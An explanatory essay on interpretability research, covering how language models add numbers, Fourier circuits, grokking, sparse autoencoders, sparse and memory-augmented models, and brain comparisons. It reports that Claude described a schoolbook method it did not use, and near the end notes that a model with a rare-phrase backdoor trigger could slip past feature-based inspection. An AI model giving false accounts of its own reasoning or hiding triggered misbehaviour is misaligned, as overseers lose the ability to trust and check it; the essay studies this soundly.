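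People also know by heart that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the schoolbook method then carries a 1 into the tens column, while Claude gets the tens from a rough estimate of the whole sum. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced that conversation and found the same two paths behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method.

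This method is mildly alien. People estimate sums, and some check an answer by its last digit, but few would combine the two to calculate the answer. Nobody could tell from the answer, 95, which method the model used, and the model's own account describes the wrong one.

Claude also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. When it completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helped it predict the year 1995. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model's method for adding last digits is therefore general and isn't limited to sums written in the usual way.

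Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their best examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which correctly answered between 77% and 98% of sums of two numbers below 100. In all three, the vector for a number roughly follows a helix. One part of it grows steadily with the number, and the rest goes round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a sits at

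(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The numbers 36, 46 and 86 are therefore all six-tenths of the way round the circle that repeats every 10, at 216 degrees. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, much as people add hours on a clock. The angle for 59 is 324 degrees, so the angle for 36 + 59 is 216 + 324 = 540 degrees. That is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same calculation gives 342 degrees, the position of 95.

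To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the vector for that number with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. The helix had 86% of the effect of the complete vector, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it had 66% of the full effect, so the vectors probably contain other useful structure.

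In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLP layers in the middle of the network then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the MLP layers combine the two helices, but they suspect the layers use standard trigonometric identities.

A helix is less foreign than it sounds, because decimal notation has the same structure. The last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two digits repeat every 100. A model that represents 36 on circles with these periods therefore holds much the same information as a person who reads a 3 and a 6. They differ mainly in how they combine numbers, since the model adds angles and the person works through columns.

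### Hundreds of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons and reached what looks like a different conclusion. In four models, including two that Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to do arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls in a certain range. On a problem such as 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer.

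The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 relevant neurons per layer made the model get almost every answer wrong.

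The models also make mistakes differently from a person using the schoolbook method, who might forget to carry. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems a model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, though they had expected it to fail when too few of its rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

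Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one, but both could be describing the same process. A neuron that responds to even results could get its input from the circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to a range of results could get its input from the linear part of the helix. Claude's two paths are also consistent with this, since the last digit could come from one circle and the estimate from the rest of the helix. However, Claude also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which the circles don't describe well.

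Some of the strangeness comes from how models read numbers. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, so the input lacks the separate digits that the schoolbook method needs. They warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Larger and newer models might too, and many now write out their working before they answer.

### Steps a person would recognise

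In other tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku takes steps much closer to a person's. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, so the model was not simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

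The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the answer changed just as it would for a person who wrongly thought that Dallas was in California. The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. People mix reasoning with familiar associations too, so the direct route doesn't make the procedure less human.

When writing verse, Claude followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, even though it produces one word at a time and could have left the rhyme until the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of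 the time.

Many human poets also choose a rhyme first and write towards it. Claude may not always do so, because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

Claude also seems to use meanings that aren't specific to one language. When it finds the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, largely the same features represent smallness and the request for an opposite. Replacing the features for "opposite" with English ones for "synonym" made Claude produce a suitable synonym in all three languages.

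Anthropic has since released its tracing tools, and researchers have used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. If they find similar steps in these models, the Claude results are less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

These examples count against storage density as an explanation. The same model adds in an unfamiliar way but plans a rhyme in a familiar one. Bits per parameter is a single number for the whole model, so it can't explain why the model handles the two tasks differently.

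### Does crowding produce strange methods?

Density could still matter if a crowded network has no room for ordinary methods and has to find unusual, compact ones. Researchers can check this in small networks, where they can work out both how much the network needs to store and how it reaches its answers.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking.

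By then the network was using a method based on Fourier components, which are waves of different frequencies:

1. It places each number a on five circles, at the angles 2πka/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. It combines the positions of the two numbers using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of their sum on each circle.
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k.

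For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1, so the total across the network's five circles is 5 if they all count equally. The network needs several circles to separate the correct answer clearly from the others. On a single circle with k = 1, the next number along would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. Across all five circles, that number scores about −2.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

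A person would add 100 and 50, then subtract 113. The network's method is alien by comparison, but the network had far more capacity than it needed to memorise the sums. It has about 227,000 parameters, and the sums it memorised contain only about 26,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 17 times as much. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured under grokking conditions, it could store almost seven times as much. It did memorise the sums before it changed methods, which confirms that they fit.

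Weight decay did put some pressure on the network to be economical, because it favours small weights and the memorised solution needed larger ones than the Fourier method. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks never learned the general method. But this pressure came from a training setting, not from a lack of space. The network had a very low storage density and still learned an alien method, which is the opposite of what the crowding explanation predicts.

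### What happens when the room changes

Other experiments vary the available space more directly. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four networks on sums and differences of single-digit numbers, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They also trained the networks on 50 facts about capital cities.

| Parameters in the arithmetic network | Held-out problems correct (10 attempts at each) | Capital cities recalled |
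|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest network seems to have learned a rule because it could not memorise, but the rule was narrow. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the sums and less than 5% of the differences right. It's also unclear whether the network had run out of capacity. The 196 arithmetic problems in its training data have 19 possible answers each, so the answers contain at most about 830 bits, while its 1,460 parameters could hold 2,920 bits at 2 bits each. Barron and White also held out only four problems. They looked only at the network's answers, so nobody knows what method it used.

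Song and Ye tested the effect of capacity more thoroughly, using division with a prime modulus. Many small networks went straight to the general solution even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the whole dataset. Song and Ye had expected such networks to start memorising first. They explain that a network first does whichever is faster, memorising or generalising, and they found that it memorises faster when the data fill less of its capacity. By their formula, a dataset that fills half of the capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, while one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Large networks therefore tend to memorise first and generalise later.

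Capacity thus affects which solution a network reaches first, even when the network could hold either. The race also predicted the size at which grokking became consistent, although the true size was typically about a third smaller. Song and Ye measured the timing but didn't examine the circuits, so their results don't show whether networks of different sizes learned the same method.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies the circuits. It varies the number of tasks that small transformers have to learn, and finds two separate points at which they stop memorising tasks and start working them out from the text they are given. The first depends on which method the model learns faster, because memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general circuit for working them out takes about as long to learn as before. The second probably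 occurs because the network can represent and retrieve only a limited number of separate tasks.

Crowding can change a network's method. In this study and Barron and White's, it pushes networks towards general solutions and away from memorised answers. Those solutions aren't necessarily human ones, as the Fourier method shows, but this gives no reason to expect fuller networks to use stranger methods. A better test would train networks of many sizes on one problem, measure how full each one is, and work out the method each has learned, but none of these studies does all three.

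### Predicting brain activity from language models

Researchers can compare a language model's internal activity with recordings of the brain, though they can't trace circuits in people as they can in Claude. People read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers run the model on the same text and save the vectors from one of its layers. They use part of the text to fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from these vectors. They then test the formula on the rest of the text by calculating how well its predictions correlate with the recordings.

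Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers usually divide the correlation by the highest value the noise allows. If that limit is 0.3 and a model reaches it, the model scores 100%, although it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the raw recordings.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best models predicted responses to sentences about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, whereas performance on other language tasks made little difference. In 2022 Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King analysed brain recordings from 102 people reading 400 separate sentences. They also found that a model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context, though they described the match as partial.

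Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a podcast, and compared the timing of the signals with the order of the layers in GPT-2 XL. Early layers best matched activity soon after each word, and later layers best matched later activity, so the order of processing in the model resembled the order in the brain's language areas. But when a word was surprising, the brain did some further processing that had no counterpart in the model.

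In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used and found that much simpler explanations accounted for most of the match. One problem was that earlier studies had shuffled the data before splitting them, which put neighbouring moments into both the fitting and the test sets. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is reading. With this kind of split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

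Feghhi's team then kept neighbouring moments together and focused on one set of recordings of people reading short passages. Models with random, untrained weights had previously scored surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain. These scores reflected only the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. After the team replaced pronouns with the words they referred to, length, position and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the trained models' score. The models' use of context added only a little.

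A lookup table of word meanings would therefore do almost as well as a language model on this test. A high score is thus weak evidence that the models and the brain take the same steps, though it doesn't show that they work differently. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth also point out that, within a single language model, the layers best at predicting the next word are not the ones that best match the brain. They suggest that models match the brain because the models' vectors capture many properties of language, whether or not the brain is also predicting words.

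A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* suggests a more specific difference. Nai Ding of Zhejiang University, a co-author, said in IBM Think's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* that the brain "sometimes sacrifices next word prediction", especially at the start of a sentence or major phrase. Ding thinks prediction becomes a lower priority at these points because the brain is busy compressing the words it has just heard into a single, more abstract representation, which takes effort. A language model doesn't lower the priority of prediction in this way, because its training rewards accurate prediction of every word.

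If Ding is right, the brain and language models have partly different goals, even if they share some methods. Randy Harris, who studies rhetoric at the University of Waterloo, gave IBM Think another explanation: people are simply more open to what might come next once a phrase has ended. Under either explanation, the finding is about how people handle a sentence as they hear it, not directly about how many bits they store per synapse over a lifetime.

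### Does the task determine the computation?

In their exchange about memory and computation, Cannell and Byrnes also disagreed about how to interpret such recordings. Cannell said that the neuroscience experiments had settled the matter. In his view, the brain's language areas and language models perform mostly the same computations on very different hardware "because the task itself determines the solution". He limited this claim to the language areas.

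Byrnes named several researchers who would disagree, then offered a thought experiment. Suppose the human visual system were a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, but scientists knew only of fully connected networks, which learn separate weights for every position. If they compared a fully connected network with the brain, they would find similar features in similar layers and might wrongly conclude that the visual system was fully connected too. The two systems would differ in how much data they needed and how they handled unusual images, but many experiments would never test those differences.

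Byrnes argues that two different designs can pass the same correlation test, and he doesn't believe that the visual system is a convolutional network. One commenter who had glanced at the first paper Cannell cited thought it supported a much weaker claim, roughly that some brain areas respond to the word "cat" just as some parts of a model do.

Research on modular addition partly supports both of them. Very different networks learn similar solutions, as Cannell would predict. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds Fourier components in networks that read their input one step at a time. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network trained with a modified learning rule still relies on a small set of frequencies, although it spreads the computation over more of them than a network trained with the usual rule. Changing the learning rule therefore doesn't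 necessarily change the method a network learns.

But while the task evidently limits the possible solutions, it allows more than one. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced two methods. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers, while the "pizza" method starts from the average of their positions on the circle. Some networks used both at once. People solve the same problems with ordinary addition and subtraction.

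Predicting language may limit them more tightly than adding two numbers does, so this comparison can't refute Cannell's claim about the language areas, but it does show that the claim needs evidence from the systems themselves. Correlation alone is weak evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a real case much like the one Byrnes imagined. They looked for repeating patterns in how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. Every model they examined, from simple word vectors more than a decade old to modern transformers, had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Even a plain count of how often each number appeared in the training text had these patterns.

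Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of about the same size on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and a modern recurrent network scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored no better than chance, even though its vectors had a stronger pattern repeating every 10 numbers than the transformer's did. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the classifier could not detect the pattern. Someone who compared only the repeating patterns would have concluded that the LSTM and the transformer represented numbers in the same way.

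## What dense storage means for interpretability

When a researcher can't explain a model's answer, the model may have looked up one of an enormous number of stored facts, or it may have used a procedure that nobody expected. Dense storage increases the number of facts, but it gives no reason to expect strange procedures.

A complete account of stored facts is long but easy to follow. Google DeepMind's researchers knew that their model was only turning athletes' names into sports, but they could not describe what each neuron contributed. An unfamiliar procedure, by contrast, may have a short description that is hard to discover. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 uses a method very unlike a person's, but that method fits in one short formula.

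Researchers can study stored facts by questioning the model and comparing its answers with a database, without explaining how neurons retrieve each one. To study a procedure, they need to trace its steps, change one, and check that the answer changes as predicted. Dense storage complicates both tasks because superposition lets many features share the same neurons, so researchers have to look for directions in the model's activity instead of assuming that each neuron represents one thing.

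### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the standard design:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vector x that one layer produces at each token.
2. Convert x into a much longer list of numbers, f = σ(Ex + b), where σ sets negative entries to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature.
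3. Rebuild the vector from the list as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust E, D, b and c to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second keeps most entries at zero.

Researchers then read the passages that activate each entry most strongly, guess what it represents, and test the guess on new text.

Interference between overlapping features limits what an SAE can recover. In the earlier example of three features sharing two neurons, A and B each appear at half strength when they occur together. No one-step encoder like an SAE's can correctly recover both each feature alone and every pair. A slower search for the sparsest combination would succeed, because A and B at full strength reproduce the vector exactly.

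*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the same kind of gap between one-step encoders and a separate search for each input. It also reports an experiment with 128 artificial features, where the researchers knew the true features. An SAE that kept the 20 most active entries recovered 98.4% of them, but one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so researchers can't check how many entries to keep this way.

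An SAE may also split one concept across several entries, or use a specialised entry in place of a general one. For example, if it has one entry for European cities and another for Paris, the general entry may stay inactive when the text mentions Paris. An inactive entry therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

### What stays unexplained

Researchers measure how much an SAE captures in at least two ways, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses both. Variance explained compares the rebuilt vectors with the originals. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. Suppose a model's average error is 3 bits per token, rises to 13 when researchers blank out a layer, and is 3.5 with the rebuilt vectors. The SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 bits, or 95%. These percentages depend on the layer, the number of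 entries and how many can be active at once, so no single figure applies to SAEs in general.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the original vector could predict about half of the SAE's error, the part of the vector it fails to reconstruct. The other half contained fewer features that an SAE had yet to learn, so adding more entries may not remove it, but it still caused a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions. When researchers edit a feature, they can preserve the original error by adding it back to the edited vector. Otherwise the edit also deletes whatever the SAE missed.

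Rare facts are especially likely to end up in the remainder. Suppose a new entry would remove one unit of squared error each time its feature appears. If the feature appears in one token in 1,000, the average error per token falls by 0.001. If it appears in one token in 10 million, the error falls by only a ten-thousandth as much. Training will therefore tend to add entries for common features, or split them more finely, before it adds one for the rare feature. There are also few examples of the rare feature to train on, only about 100 in a billion tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that choosing specialised text, or giving more weight to examples with large errors, makes rare concepts easier to find.

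Size is another difficulty. The substitute network that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, a hundredth of the 3 billion facts that a leading model might store. But a fact doesn't necessarily need its own feature. If features for "France" and "capital" together activate one for "Paris", the fact is stored in the connections between features, and even a complete list of features would leave it out.

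### Where these tools have worked

SAEs have had mixed results on tasks that simpler methods can also do. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in a test of controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied in, a method based on SAE features scored 42.3, while the same method applied to the model's ordinary vectors scored 84.5. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the difference. SAE features have also seemed useful for classifying text, but their advantage shrank when researchers compared them with a stronger classifier built on the ordinary vectors.

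In several settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights scored about as high on automated interpretability tests as SAEs trained on real models. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about how a model normally produces its answer. The survey describes a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by altering its activity along one direction. Part of that direction tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the rest could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit connected the two parts, changing the answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

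*Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, where researchers have no ready-made alternative. For tracing procedures, a related tool, the transcoder, is often more useful because it is trained to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar tool to trace how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin. Their California swap is much stronger evidence than a plausible label.

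### Training a model with fewer connections

SAEs try to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep models from becoming tangled during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

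They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the correct single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance, freezing the removed parts at their average activity. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth as large as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. It detects the opening mark, records which kind it is, and copies that information to the end of the string.

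Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and closes two if the average is high enough. A person would instead keep track of how many brackets are still open. The model's procedure is unfamiliar, but the circuit is easy to describe because it has only seven nodes and four connections.

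The circuit averages opening brackets over all the tokens, so it can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then produced it in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a procedure found in a readable model helped explain less readable ones.

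The sparse networks became easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. The team has also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Making the network larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability.

This design lowers storage density mainly by adding unused capacity. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, its position carries about 11 bits, much as the position of a synapse does. Even with another 16 bits for its value, the network could hold at most about 0.03 bits per parameter, counting the zeros.

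Much of a sparse network also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, asked a language model to write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". Such a rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the calculation. The sparse models were trained only on code or simple stories, so it is unclear how much the method would help with a large store of facts.

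Gao and colleagues have begun to apply their method to existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, the translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

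### Removing memorised material

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model had memorised from the machinery that many inputs share. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. High curvature averaged over many examples indicates shared machinery, because a direction that stores one example may have high curvature for that example and none for the rest. If its curvature is 1,000 for one example in a million and zero for the others, its average is 0.001, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every example.

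Computing every curvature exactly is impractical in a large model, so the team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used an approximation. For each MLP weight matrix, they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g of the error with respect to the outputs, over about 20 million tokens. They then found the eigenvectors (principal directions) of the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each average, defines a component of the weights, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates that component's curvature. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, they kept the components with the highest curvature, which made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

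| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

The edit almost eliminated exact recitation of training passages but raised the average error on ordinary text by only about 0.26 bits per token. A small rise in average error can therefore accompany a large loss of stored content, which is a good reason not to judge an SAE by loss recovered alone. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on companies' chief executives but changed little on the largest city in each country.

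The edit impaired arithmetic even when it left the surrounding reasoning intact. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or may calculate them with precise structures that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, the edit damaged a procedure rather than a store of facts. Curvature separates widely used parts of the model from narrowly used ones, and an unfamiliar procedure could be in either group.

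The team did not test whether the edited model was easier to interpret. Having fewer memorised details might make its shared procedures easier to trace, but the edit would also remove some of the evidence a researcher needs to explain the model's arithmetic.

### Moving facts to a separate table

Another approach is to give the model a place to look things up. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University. At each token, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, such as "Alexander the Great", and uses a fixed formula called a hash to turn them into row numbers in several large tables. It retrieves the vectors in those rows and adds them to the model's own vector, after multiplying them by a gate

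α = s(h·k/√d)

where h is the model's current vector, k is a key computed from the retrieved rows, d is their length and s squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Both vectors are first scaled to a standard size. If the retrieved material doesn't fit the context, the gate stays nearly closed.

The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in a lookup module called Engram. The module raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 48.8 to 50.7, and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by more, from 50.9 to 55.9. They think the early layers no longer have to piece names together because of the lookup. In support of this, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model.

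With Engram switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The tables matter for facts, but the size of the drop doesn't measure exactly how many facts they hold, because the rest of the network had been trained to use their input.

DeepSeek has since put 196 billion Engram parameters into a released model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) reports that blanking out the Engram tables lowers the model's accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects, from 52.4% to about 16%. The answers are still well formed but factually wrong. Storing the tables at about one bit per number instead of eight lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the compressed model named Ellen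 Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

Researchers can read the gate to see where the model relies on its memory. In that question, the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The tables are much harder to read because unrelated phrases share rows. DeepSeek's roughly 99,000 distinct tokens can form 9.8 billion pairs, and each table has about 16 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, and the model looks up each pair in eight tables to tell them apart. But a single row can still mix several phrases, much as a neuron can mix several features.

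Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) choose memory rows in *Lngram v2* using the model's internal activity instead of the words themselves, and they found groups of related meanings among the resulting codes. That makes the memory somewhat easier to interpret. The rest of the network may also become easier to interpret, but this hasn't been shown. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it reached its predictions sooner, not whether it was easier to explain.

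A model may also make little use of its added memory. In the two Metis-1.6 models in *Think Twice* (2026), the memory gates were almost shut after the final stage of training, with values no higher than 0.0141, and the developers released the models without the memory tables. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026), the memory module worked mainly as an extra pathway through the network, and the contents of its table added little.

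Storing facts as text gives researchers a memory they can read directly. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that query a database while they generate text. Training doesn't reward them for predicting the answers the database returns, which makes them less likely to memorise those answers. Researchers can make such a model forget a fact by deleting its record from the database. *Co-LMLM* (2026) uses a more flexible index, because many facts don't fit a record with a subject, a relation and an object. With both designs, researchers still have to work out what the network does with the facts it retrieves.

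### Is a partial explanation enough?

Packing rules out a full explanation that a person could hold in mind. If GPT-4 stores 144 billion bits of facts, as the chatbots' guess implies, an account that predicts them all needs at least that many bits. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need more than 450 years to read it. Software could still search the account, so its length would not stop anyone from checking a particular fact.

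Gao and colleagues raise a different worry, that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. Moving every fact into a database would not solve this, because the problem would be in the model's procedures. Even if simple descriptions exist, Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, which people might need automated tools to understand.

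But many purposes don't require a full explanation. Someone who wants to know how a model adds, or whether it plans its rhymes, can study the steps it uses across many inputs without examining most of its stored facts. The curvature results support this for logical reasoning, which survived the loss of much that the model had memorised. Gao's team proposes training a sparse counterpart to a large model for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This could provide evidence about whether the large model is safe to use, though it would not explain the whole model.

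A study of shared procedures leaves out rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains one unusual phrase, for example, has stored a rare item. An SAE might miss that item too, because features that rarely appear do little to reduce its training loss. A researcher looking for such a trigger would have to test the model on a wide range of inputs, even if they understood its usual methods well.

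## When to assume a model reasons like a person

Few people who use a language model can trace its circuits, so they tend to judge it by its writing, as they would judge a person who wrote the same thing. Newman gives the example of a bar exam. A person who passes can probably learn to practise law, because few people pick up that much legal knowledge without also learning to apply it, but a model might pick up the knowledge alone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a related habit of ranking every kind of intelligence on a single scale, with humans as the benchmark.

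### From a test score to a general ability

In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025), Newman contrasted accumulated knowledge with the ability to handle new problems, which psychologists call crystallised and fluid intelligence. He thought that models' superhuman knowledge was hiding their weakness on new problems. For example, he wrote that when models solved very hard problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, they mostly did so "the wrong way", either by knowing an obscure theorem that made the problem easy or by grinding through a long calculation.

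Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models were weaker than people in many specific ways, but that these differences were a matter of degree and shrinking. He pointed out that often solving problems the wrong way is different from always doing so. He expected models to become good enough at new problems while still relying on their knowledge, as an experienced older professional does.

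Newman and Greenblatt also disagreed about how well people do on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. Newman cited a score of 98% for science and engineering graduates, well above any model at the time. Greenblatt cited a study in which people got 65%, which put the best models within the human range. Newman conceded that he had not supported his broader claims, but he still doubted that the field was on course to fix the weakness.

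A test score can't show whether a model reasoned or remembered the answer, because both knowledge and reasoning raise the score. Researchers change the questions to find out. Suppose a model correctly answers that a shop with 12 lamps has seven left after selling five. If it worked this out, it should answer eight when the shop sells four, and still answer seven when only the wording changes. If it remembered the answer, it may still say seven when the shop sells four, and get the reworded question wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this logic to check whether models that answer without written working have memorised the problem.

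A model can answer a reworded question correctly without reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) places a third category, comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning. A model may recognise a familiar question in unfamiliar words because it has learned which words tend to occur together. A stronger test of reasoning has to change what the model must work out.

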